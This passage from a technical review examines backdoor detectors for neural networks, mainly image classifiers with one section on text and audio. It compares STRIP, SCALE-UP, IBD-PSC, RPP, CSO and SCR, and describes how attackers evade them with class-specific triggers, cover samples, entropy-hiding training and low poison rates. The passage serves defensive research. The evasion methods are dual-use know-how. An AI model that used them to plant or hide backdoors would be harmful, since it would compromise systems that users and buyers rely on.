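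STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image. Gao and colleagues violated this assumption with a CIFAR-10 backdoor meant to make the model label triggered images from seven source classes as "horse", but not triggered images of ships or lorries. The backdoor succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from the source classes, compared with 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of lorries.

As with TaCT, cover samples make the network depend on the source class as well as the trigger, and blending obscures the source class. Triggered inputs still had a visibly different distribution of scores from clean ones. A defender with examples of both could use this difference, but a threshold based on clean inputs alone did not reliably separate them. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP is ineffective against triggers that depend on the source class. They suggest examining inputs with extremely low scores offline,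 because these are more likely to contain a trigger.

STRIP's threat model excluded these attacks, partly because an attacker interested in particular inputs could use adversarial examples instead. These are inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model, so the attacker needs no access to training. The argument is weaker for an attacker who wants one reusable trigger, such as a sticker, that works on every member of a few classes.

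A trigger that works on any clean image may still fail when that image is blended with another. *MISA* (2021) found traffic-sign models in which inputs with triggers over the main part of the image scored higher than clean inputs, whereas STRIP relies on them scoring lower.

### Models trained to hide the gap

An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train a model to give clean and triggered inputs similar scores. Gao and colleagues trained such a model on CIFAR-10, and no score threshold could separate its clean inputs from its triggered ones. The backdoor still worked on 99.95% of triggered inputs, and clean accuracy was 86.6%, less than a percentage point below that of the ordinary backdoored network with the same trigger.

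The model could instead be detected from its scores on clean inputs, which did not follow a bell curve. They were always above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32, while the ordinary backdoored network averaged 1.11. Gao and colleagues saw the same abnormal pattern on traffic signs and argue that the defender would notice it while setting the threshold, before any triggered input arrives.

This check tests the model itself and requires only clean images, which would suit a buyer. But it detects only one way of hiding a backdoor. All five networks in the main test contained backdoors, and their scores on clean images looked normal. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) showed that an attacker can also avoid the abnormal scores, using a backdoor that kept the scores of clean and triggered inputs nearly the same as before the attack.

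### From a suspicious input to a suspicious model

An alarm from STRIP does not by itself show that a model has a backdoor, because a detector with a false positive rate of 1% also raises alarms on a model without one. Gao and colleagues write that once STRIP has caught a triggered input, the model is most likely malicious. That would follow if the defender knew that the input contained a planted trigger, but the defender knows only that STRIP raised an alarm.

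*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) described the same problem for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. If a test is right 99% of the time and the event it looks for occurs once in 10,000 cases, only about 1% of its alarms are genuine, because ordinary cases are so much more common.

Suppose a backdoored model receives a million inputs, of which 100 contain the trigger, and STRIP catches all 100 at a false positive rate of 1%. It also rejects 9,999 clean inputs, for a total of 10,099 alarms. If the model had no backdoor, STRIP would raise about 10,000. Chance makes that number vary by about 100 in either direction, so the defender could not tell from the count whether the model had a backdoor.

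A stricter threshold helps when the scores of clean and triggered inputs are as far apart as on CIFAR-10. If the defender sets the threshold at the lowest score among 2,000 clean inputs, the expected FPR is about 0.05%. The million inputs then produce around 500 false alarms and 100 genuine ones, so one alarm in six is real. If no clean input has scored below 0.029, a score of 0.00000001 is much stronger evidence of a trigger than a score just under the threshold. The defender can look for a common feature in the most extreme inputs and test whether adding it to other images changes the prediction.

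The absence of alarms is even less informative, because STRIP can only detect triggered inputs and an attacker may wait months before sending one. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, classifies STRIP as data inspection, which it treats separately from model inspection.

A model may also respond to a trigger that nobody planted. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such natural triggers in image classifiers trained on clean data, much as *ABS* had found antler patches that made its models classify images as deer. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the image changed 93.8% of predictions to a single class. If STRIP flags an image containing such a patch, it has correctly detected a dangerous input, even though the model's supplier has done nothing wrong.

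STRIP often does not flag images that contain a natural trigger. Tao and colleagues ran it on 20 clean ImageNet models at a false positive rate of 1%, using 1,000 clean images and 1,000 with a natural trigger. With small triggers that worked on images of any class, it caught more than 80% of the triggered images in only three models. With triggers meant for a single source class, it did so in only one. They think natural triggers resemble the ordinary features that the network has learned, and so get lost among the features of the superimposed image.

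## Later perturbation tests and the cases that defeat them, from 2020

Hiding a backdoor from STRIP can reduce a model's accuracy. In a 2020 experiment reported in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, retraining gave an MNIST digit classifier nearly identical STRIP scores for clean and triggered images, without the abnormal values that Gao and colleagues expected would reveal such models. Accuracy on clean images was 97.4% and the attack success rate was 95.2%, compared with 99.1% and almost 100% for a backdoor not trained to evade STRIP. The experiment covered only handwritten digits, so it does not show how much evasion would lower either figure on harder data.

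STRIP also misses many triggers that were not designed to evade it. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.989 against the small patch from *BadNets*, but only 0.475 against the image-warping attack WaNet and 0.498 against ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. Superimposing a second photograph probably disrupts such subtle triggers as much as it disrupts the objects in the image. Later tests also check for unnaturally stable predictions, but they use other kinds of perturbation.

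### Text and sound

Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended STRIP to text and audio as STRIP-ViTA. For audio, they added another recording to each copy of the input. For text, they replaced 70% of the words in each copy, at random positions, with the most distinctive words from another text. They also found that the images used for blending need not resemble the model's own data, since traffic signs worked as overlays for CIFAR-10 photographs and vice versa.

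| Data and network | Triggered inputs missed at 3% FPR | Triggered inputs missed at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent network | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Spoken digits, network reading the sound wave | 5.30% | 7.10% |
| Spoken digits, network reading a spectrogram | 5.45% | 7.80% |

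The result for film reviews depends on taking replacement words only from reviews of the opposite class, which reduced the miss rate from 10.3% to 2.05% at a 3% false positive rate. With only two classes, positive and negative, about half of the replacement words would otherwise come from reviews that support the original prediction.

The average miss rates in the abstract, 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio at this FPR, are too favourable. The three text results average 1.9%. The audio figure covers only one of the two networks and excludes triggered recordings on which the backdoor failed.

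Replacing so many words also removes much of the trigger. The film-review trigger had seven words in a 100-word text, so copies keep about two of them on average. The test works only if the backdoor responds to part of its trigger. A one-word trigger would disappear from 70% of the copies.

The backdoor must also be strong. STRIP-ViTA missed no triggered images in Gao and colleagues' own image models, where the backdoors worked every time. On another group's published model, where the attack success rate was 97.4%, it missed 7.3% of triggered images at a 3% false-positive rate. They regard this as inherent in the method, since a stronger attack is easier to detect.

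### Brightening and corrupting the image

SCALE-UP multiplies all the pixel values of an image and checks whether the predicted class changes. Earlier work had found that a brighter trigger works at least as well as the original. The defender does not know where the trigger is, so Guo and colleagues brighten the whole image. The score is

SPC(*x*) = (number of multipliers *n* for which *C*(*n* · *x*) = *C*(*x*)) / (number of multipliers)

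where *C*(*x*) is the class predicted for image *x*. The multipliers might be 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the method cuts anything above 1 back to 1.

Suppose the model classifies a clean photograph as a dog. For the five brightened versions it predicts dog, bird, plane, plane and plane. Only one of the five matches the original prediction, so the score is 1/5 = 0.2. A triggered image that the model classifies as a horse keeps that label in all five versions and scores 1. A defender who rejects images scoring above 0.5 rejects only the triggered image.

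This score directly measures whether predictions agree, which STRIP's average entropy does not. The basic form of SCALE-UP also requires less access, since it needs only predicted labels and no clean images. However, the score is coarse, because five multipliers allow only six different values. If 5% of clean images score 1, a defender who wants to catch any triggered images must accept an FPR of at least 5%.

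Clean images from some classes keep their label more often than those from other classes. If the defender has a few clean images per class, a second version of the method corrects for this using the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the predicted class.

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out a weakness caused by the upper limit on pixel values. If the trigger is a white square with a value of 1 on a grey background of 0.4, multiplying by 3 turns both white, and the trigger disappears. A clean image with only black and white pixels does not change when multiplied, so it scores 1 and causes a false alarm.

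The theory behind SCALE-UP gives little support for using it at low poison rates. Guo and colleagues prove that a triggered image keeps its label as the poison rate approaches 50%. Their proof also replaces the neural network with a simpler model, though they suggest that the result extends to networks that have overfitted the poisoned samples.

TeCo, another method from 2023, applies many common corruptions, such as blur and noise, at increasing strength and records the strength at which each one changes the prediction. According to *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the method assumes that clean images withstand different corruptions about equally well. A trigger may survive a change in brightness but not a slight blur. Suppose the prediction for a clean image changes at strengths 3, 3 and 4 under three corruptions, and the prediction for a triggered image changes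 at 5, 1 and 5. The wider spread reveals the trigger. TeCo therefore needs some corruptions to destroy the trigger much sooner than others, whereas STRIP needs the trigger to survive every disturbance.

### Disturbing the model instead of the input

Unlike pixel values, a network's weights have no upper limit. IBD-PSC therefore leaves the image unchanged and amplifies parts of the model. It uses batch normalisation layers, which many image networks contain. Such a layer turns an activation *a* into

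*b* = γ(*a* − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations, and training determines γ and β. Multiplying both γ and β by 1.5 makes the layer's output 1.5 times as large. Hou and colleagues start near the end of the network and work backwards, creating several modified copies in which more and more layers are amplified. They use several layers because amplifying just one can require an unreasonably large factor.

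Let *ŷ* be the class that the original model predicts, and *p*ᵢ(*ŷ*) the probability that modified copy *i* gives to this class. With *n* copies, the score is

PSC(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *p*ᵢ(*ŷ*).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15 to a clean image's original class on three copies of the image. The score is their average, 0.45. For a triggered image, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.9 separates the two.

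Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that enough amplification makes a backdoored network assign even clean inputs to the target class. Triggered inputs are already assigned to that class, so their predictions do not change. The same argument suggests that clean images that truly belong to the target class could cause false alarms, because they should also keep their label. In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell at nearly the same rate for images with and without the trigger.

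The method requires full access to the model, so a customer who can only query it through an online service cannot use it. It also needs some clean images to decide how many layers to amplify.

PSBD, published in 2025, disturbs the model with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some neurons. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but PSBD turns it on at prediction time. It runs each training sample through the network several times and measures the average fall in the probability of the originally predicted class. A sample whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.97 is more suspicious than one whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60. PSBD does not need batch normalisation or an image operation that the trigger survives. It does need the backdoor to keep working when some neurons are switched off, which may not happen if the backdoor depends on only a few neurons.

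### A guaranteed false positive rate

All these tests need a threshold. STRIP sets its threshold using a normal distribution, and STRIP-ViTA uses the ranked scores of clean inputs. Neither method accounts for the chance that the clean sample is unrepresentative.

Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, presented a solution at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. It works with almost any score, provided that high values indicate a trigger. The defender chooses the highest acceptable FPR, α, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ. With *n* clean samples, the threshold λ is the value for which

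*F̂*(λ) = 1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

where *F̂*(λ) is the share of clean samples that score at most λ. The square root is a safety margin for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true FPR is then no higher than α.

For α = 5%, δ = 5% and 1,000 clean samples, the margin is 0.043 and *F̂*(λ) is 0.993. To guarantee an FPR of 5%, the defender must therefore set a threshold that only seven of the 1,000 clean samples exceed, or 0.7%. A stricter threshold can miss more triggered inputs. For the recurrent network trained on consumer complaints, STRIP-ViTA missed 1.3% of triggered texts at an FPR of 5%, but 19.6% at 1%. With 1,000 samples, the defender cannot guarantee an FPR of 1%, because the margin alone exceeds it. That guarantee would require more than 18,000 clean samples.

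The guarantee does not limit the number of missed triggers, because the calculation uses only clean data. A detector that assigned random scores would also satisfy it, flagging at most 5% of clean inputs and the same share of triggered ones. Xian and colleagues note that nothing can be proved about detection power without some assumption about the triggered data, which the defender has not seen. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, two scores with the same guarantee performed very differently against WaNet: STRIP had an AUROC of 0.39, while a score based on the distance of an input's activations from those of clean images reached 0.93.

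The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that future clean inputs come from the same distribution as the clean sample. If a camera's clean sample comes from summer, for instance, its winter images could cause more false alarms than the guarantee allows.

### When the model labels every pixel

Semantic segmentation models assign a class to each pixel instead of to the whole image. A self-driving car can use one to distinguish the road from vehicles and pedestrians. A backdoor may change only part of the output, for example by labelling a car as road.

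Zhang and colleagues adapted STRIP to this task by calculating the entropy for each pixel and combining the values into one score per image. Against nine attacks, its AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, which is at chance or slightly worse, and it never detected more than 11% of the triggered images. Eight of the nine attacks had success rates of at least 79%, so weak backdoors cannot explain these results.

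Zhang and colleagues argue that changing a limited number of pixels does not disturb the statistics of the whole image enough to be detected. Suppose a car covers 5% of an image and the trigger reduces the entropy of its pixels from 1 to 0. If the score is an average over all pixels, it falls by only 0.05, which ordinary differences between street scenes could easily hide.

TeCo did little better. At its most sensitive setting, it caught between 12% and 38% of triggered images, with reported AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.61. These AUROCs change with the threshold, which a true AUROC cannot do, so they are probably averages of the detection rate and the share of clean images correctly accepted. If so, the best result was a detection rate of 38% with about 16% of clean images wrongly flagged. The adapted version flags an image when corruption reduces the quality of its segmentation too much, whereas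 the original compares how well the image withstands different corruptions.

### When one class dominates the data

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested detectors on training sets with classes of very different sizes. In the most extreme version of CIFAR-10, one class was 200 times as large as each of the other nine. If the large class kept all its 5,000 images, the others had 25 each. The attacks all targeted the large class and had success rates above 90%. The table shows averages over ten attacks, including RPP, the researchers' own method.

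| Detector | TPR, balanced | FPR, balanced | TPR, 200:1 | FPR, 200:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 57% | 17% | 10% | 19% |
| SCALE-UP | 79% | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| IBD-PSC | 91% | 10% | 43% | 24% |
| RPP | 95% | 9% | 59% | 13% |

With the unbalanced data, SCALE-UP performed at chance, and STRIP flagged a larger share of clean samples than of poisoned ones. IBD-PSC kept some of its ability to detect poison, but even against the simple *BadNets* patch, its TPR fell from 99% to 52% and its FPR rose from 5% to 18%.

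A network trained on such data tends to predict the large class whatever the input. Lin and colleagues argue that this keeps predictions for clean images stable when SCALE-UP brightens them, as a trigger would. For STRIP, they suggest that clean images from small classes naturally have low entropy. Their explanation for IBD-PSC is less convincing because it refers to maximum-margin statistics, which that method does not use.

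RPP adds random noise to a sample and measures how much the class probabilities change. For *J* noisy copies, the score is

Δ(*x*) = (1/*J*) Σⱼ maxₖ | *p*ₖ(*x*) − *p*ₖ(*x* + εⱼ) |

where *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k* and εⱼ is the noise added to copy *j*. If noise changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, that copy contributes 0.3. Low scores are suspicious. Lin and colleagues used three copies and took the sixth-lowest score among 100 clean images as the threshold, which should produce an average FPR of about 6%.

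In tests with the *BadNets* attack, the measured FPR ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%. With 100 clean images, chance would typically shift it by only two or three percentage points. A more likely cause is that the clean images did not represent the data under inspection. When Lin and colleagues drew them from the same unbalanced distribution as the training set, the FPR never exceeded 13.7%. The network had also trained on the inspected samples but not on the clean images, which may make its predictions for the inspected samples more stable.

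Lin and colleagues describe RPP as certified because a theorem is supposed to guarantee that it detects every sufficiently large trigger. The condition is

trigger size ≥ σ( Φ⁻¹(*p* − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(*p̄*) ).

Trigger size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and σ is the strength of the noise. *p* is the probability the model gives the triggered image of belonging to the target class, and *p̄* is an upper limit on the chance that the model assigns a noisy version without the trigger to that class. ζ is an upper limit on the triggered image's score, which RPP sets to the alarm threshold. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 1, *p* = 0.99, ζ = 0.10 and *p̄* = 0.05, the theorem guarantees detection of any trigger of size 2.87 or more.

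The proof appears to show only that RPP misses triggers below this size, not that it catches all larger ones. It assumes that the score is no higher than ζ, meaning that RPP flags the sample, and deduces that the trigger must have at least this size. A large trigger that stops working when noise is added would still produce a high score and escape detection. The evidence that RPP detects triggers therefore comes from its experiments, not from the theorem.

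## What happens when under one per cent of the data is poisoned

Few experiments test the common worry that backdoor detectors barely beat chance when the poison rate is below 1%. Their results differ depending on whether the detector examines models, inputs or training samples. A low rate can make a backdoor harder to detect because the network may learn the trigger only weakly, or because the poisoned samples may be too small a part of their class to stand out statistically. Some experiments also used attacks that would have been hard to detect at any poison rate.

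### Judging whole models at a poison rate of 0.1%

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports a demanding test of model-level detectors, in which the researchers looked for the lowest poison rate at which each attack still succeeded roughly 90% of the time. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, they chose 0.1%, or 50 images, and the backdoor worked on 99.9% of triggered inputs. They trained ten backdoored models for each attack and ten clean ones for comparison. They ran each detector five times on every model because the detectors start their searches from random values.

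Most of these detectors use trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch, and PT-RED for a faint pattern added to the whole image. UNICORN and BTI-DBF don't assume a particular kind of trigger, and train a small network to imitate what the trigger does. MM-BD looks for an unusually wide winning margin instead of a trigger. The table shows the share of models detected, with each attack's poison rate in the heading. The chessboard attack adds a faint pattern to the whole image, and Bpp reduces the number of colours.

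| Detector | Clean models flagged | BadNets, 0.1% | Chessboard, 0.5% | Single pixel, 0.5% | Bpp, 1% | WaNet, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 48% | 54% | 52% | 38% | 40% | 56% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 34% |
| PT-RED | 38% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 46% |
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 26% |
| MM-BD | 14% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| MM-BD with CSO | 4% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 88% |

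A detection counted only if the detector identified the correct target class. All these methods score each class and flag the model when one class's score stands out. If the wrong class stands out, something other than the backdoor probably caused the flag, such as very distinctive ordinary features of that class, and the detector might have flagged a clean model for the same reason.

This rule lowers the score expected from chance. UNICORN detected 54% of the models with the *BadNets* backdoor and flagged 48% of the clean ones. A detector that flagged 48% of all models at random, and named one of the ten classes at random, would score only 4.8% on the backdoored models, so UNICORN does find some trace of the target class. The result is less useful to a buyer who only wants to know whether to reject a model, because the paper does not report how many backdoored models UNICORN flagged while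 naming the wrong class. UNICORN's yes-or-no verdict may be only slightly better than chance or much better.

BTI-DBF was not useful in this test because it flagged every clean model. Its 72% score shows only how often it would find the target class if the buyer already knew that the model had a backdoor. A stricter threshold reduced its false alarms to 60% but also reduced its detections to 12%. The original papers reported detection rates of 95% for UNICORN and 100% for BTI-DBF against the same kind of patch at a 5% poison rate.

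Neural Cleanse and MM-BD did far better than chance when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. The results were worse on German traffic signs, where 0.1% is about 39 images. UNICORN detected 12% of the backdoored models, BTI-DBF 18%, MM-BD 52% and Neural Cleanse 72%. Neural Cleanse also flagged 38% of the clean traffic-sign models, too many for a buyer to rely on it alone.

All these percentages are based on ten models per group. A detector that flagged none of ten clean models could still have an actual false positive rate of about 26%, so the 4% in the last row is a rough estimate.

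### Searching outside the ordinary features of a class

The last row shows the effect of class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), the method the paper introduces. A target class can stand out because of its ordinary features and the trigger, while any other class has only its ordinary features. At a low poison rate, the trigger's contribution may be smaller than the natural differences between classes. CSO suppresses the ordinary features so that mostly the trigger's contribution remains.

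The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which gives class *k* the score *w*ₖ · *y* for an input *y*. The highest score any input of length 1 can reach is the length of *w*ₖ. For a class without a backdoor, training builds *w*ₖ from that class's clean samples. For the target class *t*, it adds a multiple of a triggered sample *b*:

*w*ₜ = (combination of clean samples) + α*b*.

If the search is limited to inputs perpendicular to all the clean samples of the class being tested, a class without a backdoor scores exactly zero. The target class still gets a score from the part of α*b* that is perpendicular to its clean samples.

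In an invented example with three classes, the clean samples contribute a length of 9 to "deer", 5 to "lorry" and 6 to "plane". The target is "plane", to which the trigger adds a perpendicular component of length 4. The ordinary search scores "deer" at 9, "lorry" at 5 and "plane" at √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.2, so it wrongly ranks "deer" highest. With the restriction, the scores are 0, 0 and 4, so "plane" ranks highest.

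Deep networks are not linear, so CSO approximates this restriction in two steps:

1. For each class, find a mask *v* with a value between 0 and 1 for every activation in the last convolutional layer. The network should still recognise the class from the masked activations, and should fail to recognise it from what the mask removes.
2. Run the detector's usual search, but penalise any candidate whose activations resemble the masked activations of clean images from the class.

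With *n* clean images *x*ᵢ, the penalty for a candidate input *z* is

*C*(*z*) = (1/*n*) Σ max(0, cos(*S*(*z*), *v* ⊙ *S*(*x*ᵢ)))

where *S* gives the activations, ⊙ multiplies them by the mask one by one, and cos is 1 for two sets of activations that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. MM-BD with CSO then maximises

(score of the tested class − highest score of any other class) − λ*C*(*z*)

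and checks whether one class reaches an unusually wide margin. The researchers set λ to 400 to balance the two parts.

CSO can also be added to other searches. Against the patch attack on CIFAR-10 at a 0.1% poison rate, it raised PT-RED's detection rate from 0% to 54% and Neural Cleanse's from 90% to 100%, although Neural Cleanse still flagged 30% of the clean models. MM-BD needs no images on its own, but with CSO it needs ten clean images per class. Five per class worked nearly as well, but with only one, it flagged 30% of the clean models.

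The method depends on the trigger producing different activations from those of the target class. For *BadNets*, the similarity between triggered images and clean images of the target class was 0.32 in the deepest layer examined, compared with 0.56 among the clean images themselves. For Bpp, the figures were 0.63 and 0.73. Suppressing the ordinary features probably also removes much of the Bpp trigger, which may be why CSO found only 36% of those models. The type of network also affects detection. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, MM-BD with CSO detected 78% of the *BadNets* models, compared with 42% for MM-BD alone.

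### Run-time detectors on ImageNet

The main evidence on input-level detection at poison rates below 1% comes from the attack paper by Lin and colleagues. Their attack on ImageNet makes all 1,000 classes targets, each with its own faint trigger spread over the whole image. They tested STRIP, which blends each input with other images, SCALE-UP, which brightens the input, and IBD-PSC, which amplifies parts of the model. The last three columns of the table show each method's AUROC.

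| Poison rate | Poisoned images per class | Attack success rate | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 72.0% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.39% | 5 | 85.8% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.62% | 8 | 93.8% | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The abstract gives a success rate of "up to 91.3%" at poison rates "as low as 0.16%", but the 91.3% comes from further tests at 0.62%. At 0.16%, more than a quarter of the triggered images did not produce the attacker's result.

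STRIP and SCALE-UP had AUROCs below 0.5 at every poison rate, so they tended to rate triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. This is probably because blending or brightening destroys the faint trigger and leaves an image that is harder for the network to classify than an untouched one. A weak backdoor would only pull the AUROC towards 0.5, since images on which the trigger fails should score like clean ones.

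IBD-PSC ranked inputs better at the two higher rates, but this did not lead to reliable detection at its usual threshold. At 0.39%, its AUROC was 0.75 but its F1 score was 0.05. F1 combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiment cannot show that the low poison rate caused these failures, because Lin and colleagues did not test the detectors on an ordinary patch at the same rates or on their own attack at 5%. They were also presenting a new attack, so they had little reason to adjust the detectors to it.

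Two model-level detectors, MM-BD and BARBIE, also classified every backdoored model as clean. MM-BD flags a model when its p-value, the probability of so wide a margin arising without a backdoor, falls below 0.05. The p-value rose with the poison rate, from 0.075 to 0.120 to 0.129, so the models looked less suspicious as the poison increased. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the low rate were hiding the backdoor. BARBIE found two, three and four anomalies at the three rates, and needed five to flag a model. Both methods rely on at most a few classes standing out, but here every class was a target.

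### Nine detectors of poisoned samples

In a broader comparison of sample-level detection, Yang and colleagues tested their own method, SCR, and eight others on 30 combinations of attack and data set, five of which had a poison rate below 1%. The table gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, both in per cent. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. BAAT is a clean-label attack that uses a natural attribute of the picture as its trigger, so the trigger looks different in every image.

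| | TaCT, CIFAR-100 | BAAT, CIFAR-100 | Adap-Blend, Tiny ImageNet | TaCT, Tiny ImageNet | BAAT, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Cover samples | 0.75% | none | 0.3% | 0.3% | none |
| Within-class share | 33% | 10% | 38% | 29% | 50% |
| PSBD | 2.8 / 1.4 | 0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 3.6 | 9.0 / 3.4 | 0.4 / 2.8 |
| SCAn | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |
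| FLARE | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 1.0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 |
| Beatrix | 3.2 / 4.2 | 94.0 / 3.8 | 7.0 / 5.3 | 35.0 / 5.2 | 0 / 5.3 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 17.6 / 5.0 | 98.0 / 5.0 | 29.3 / 5.0 | 79.0 / 5.0 | 90.0 / 5.0 |
| AGPD | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.2 | 97.7 / 33.4 | 98.0 / 36.0 | 96.8 / 36.9 |
| SPECTRE | 85.2 / 0.1 | 100 / 0 | 56.0 / 0.1 | 89.0 / 0 | 40.4 / 0.2 |
| Confusion training | 95.2 / 1.5 | 98.0 / 1.8 | 85.0 / 3.9 | 99.5 / 1.6 | 0 / 1.7 |
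| SCR | 100 / 1.0 | 100 / 0.1 | 98.7 / 0.3 | 100 / 0.6 | 100 / 0.3 |

Three of the nine methods did little or no better than chance. PSBD, which switches off random neurons, never found more than 9% of the poisoned samples, and in three of the five settings it flagged a larger share of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones. FLARE, which combines activations from several layers, found no poisoned samples. SCAn could not identify the poisoned class.

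Other methods worked well in some settings. Confusion training, which makes the network forget ordinary features, found at least 85% of the poison in four settings and none in the fifth. It missed all the BAAT samples at 0.25% on Tiny ImageNet, although it caught 98% of them at the lower rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-100. SPECTRE's results are too favourable because Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned samples. AGPD, which uses gradients as well as activations, caught nearly all the poison on Tiny ImageNet but also flagged more than a third of the clean images.

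### How SCR uses clean references

SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned samples in all 30 combinations. Like many older methods, it looks for samples whose activations differ from those of their class, but it first tries to explain each difference with clean images:

1. Take 30 trusted images from the sample's labelled class and record their activations.
2. Find the weighted average of these activations that comes closest to the sample's own activations. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.
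3. Subtract this average. The remainder, called the residual, is what the clean images could not explain.
4. For each class, check whether many residuals point in the same direction, and continue only with classes where this shared shift is unusually strong compared with other classes.
5. In those classes, flag the samples whose residuals extend furthest in the shared direction, using the clean images to set the threshold.

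If *h* is the sample's activations and *h*ⱼ those of trusted image *j*, the second step finds weights αⱼ that minimise

‖*h* − Σ αⱼ*h*ⱼ‖² + λ Σ αⱼ²

where the last term discourages the method from relying on one or two images.

In an invented example that ignores the last term, a class has two trusted images with activations (0, 0) and (4, 0). A clean sample at (0, 0) is 2 away from the class average of (2, 0). A trigger that adds 2 to the second activation moves a sample by the same distance, so distance from the average does not separate clean samples from poisoned ones. SCR can rebuild the clean sample exactly, leaving a residual of (0, 0). For a poisoned sample at (3, 2), the closest weighted average it can form is (3, 0), leaving a residual of (0, 2), which is the effect of the trigger alone.

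Yang and colleagues tested how much each part of SCR contributes. Replacing the individual reconstruction with the class average cut the mean detection rate on Tiny ImageNet from 99.8% to 44.4%. Skipping the fourth step and applying the last step to every class raised the false positive rate from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%. SCR flagged nothing on the original, unpoisoned data sets.

SCR needs many trusted clean images. At thirty per class, Tiny ImageNet requires 6,000, equal to 6% of its training set. SCR also assumes a single target class. If an attack targeted every class, as the one by Lin and colleagues does, the fourth step would have no normal classes for comparison. Yang and colleagues list such attacks as future work.

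### Separating the poison rate from the attack

In all five settings with less than 1% poison, poisoned samples made up 10% to 50% of the target class, because the classes in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are small. These settings do not cover poison that is also rare within its class, as in the *BadNets* models above, where the share was about 1%. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments, spectral signatures failed at shares of roughly 1% to 5%.

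For the BAAT attack, a tenfold drop in the overall poison rate made little difference to detection when the poisoned share of the target class stayed the same. Yang and colleagues ran the attack at a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on CIFAR-100, altering 10% of the target class in both cases. Each method's detection rate differed by no more than eight percentage points between the two. PSBD, FLARE, AGPD and SCAn failed at both rates, while the other five methods had detection rates of at least 89% at both.

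PSBD's other failures may also have little to do with the poison rate. At a rate of 1%, it caught 90% of the Adap-Blend samples on CIFAR-10 but only 10% on CIFAR-100. Something about CIFAR-100, perhaps its larger number of classes, made the method fail even at 1%.

The design of the attack can matter a great deal. The CSO paper planted the *BadNets* patch so that it was meant to work only on images from one source class. It kept the poison rate at 0.1% and varied the number of cover samples.

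| Cover samples, share of training set | Attack success rate | Other classes' triggered images sent to the target class | Models detected by MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 54% | 96% |
| 0.05% | 94% | 29% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 25% | 70% |
| 0.2% | 87% | 12% | 62% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 12% | 46% |

Detection fell by half, although the poison rate stayed the same and the backdoor worked almost as well. On a vision transformer, the version with cover samples reduced the detection rate from 78% to 20%.

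The poison rate also affects detection when the trigger stays the same. In the CSO experiments, raising the rate from 1% to 10% for Bpp increased MM-BD's detection rate from 0% to 66% without CSO and from 36% to 88% with it. For WaNet, raising the poison rate from 5% to 10% added eight percentage points both with and without CSO.

Backdoors are probably harder to detect at low poison rates partly because the network sees fewer examples of the trigger and learns it less strongly. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) found that sample-level detectors became unstable when the poison rate was low or the trigger faint, and that across attacks, stronger backdoors were easier to detect. The paper therefore trains the network with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights that keep the error low even after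 small changes to them. It reports that this strengthens the backdoor and raises the average detection rate by 34 points.

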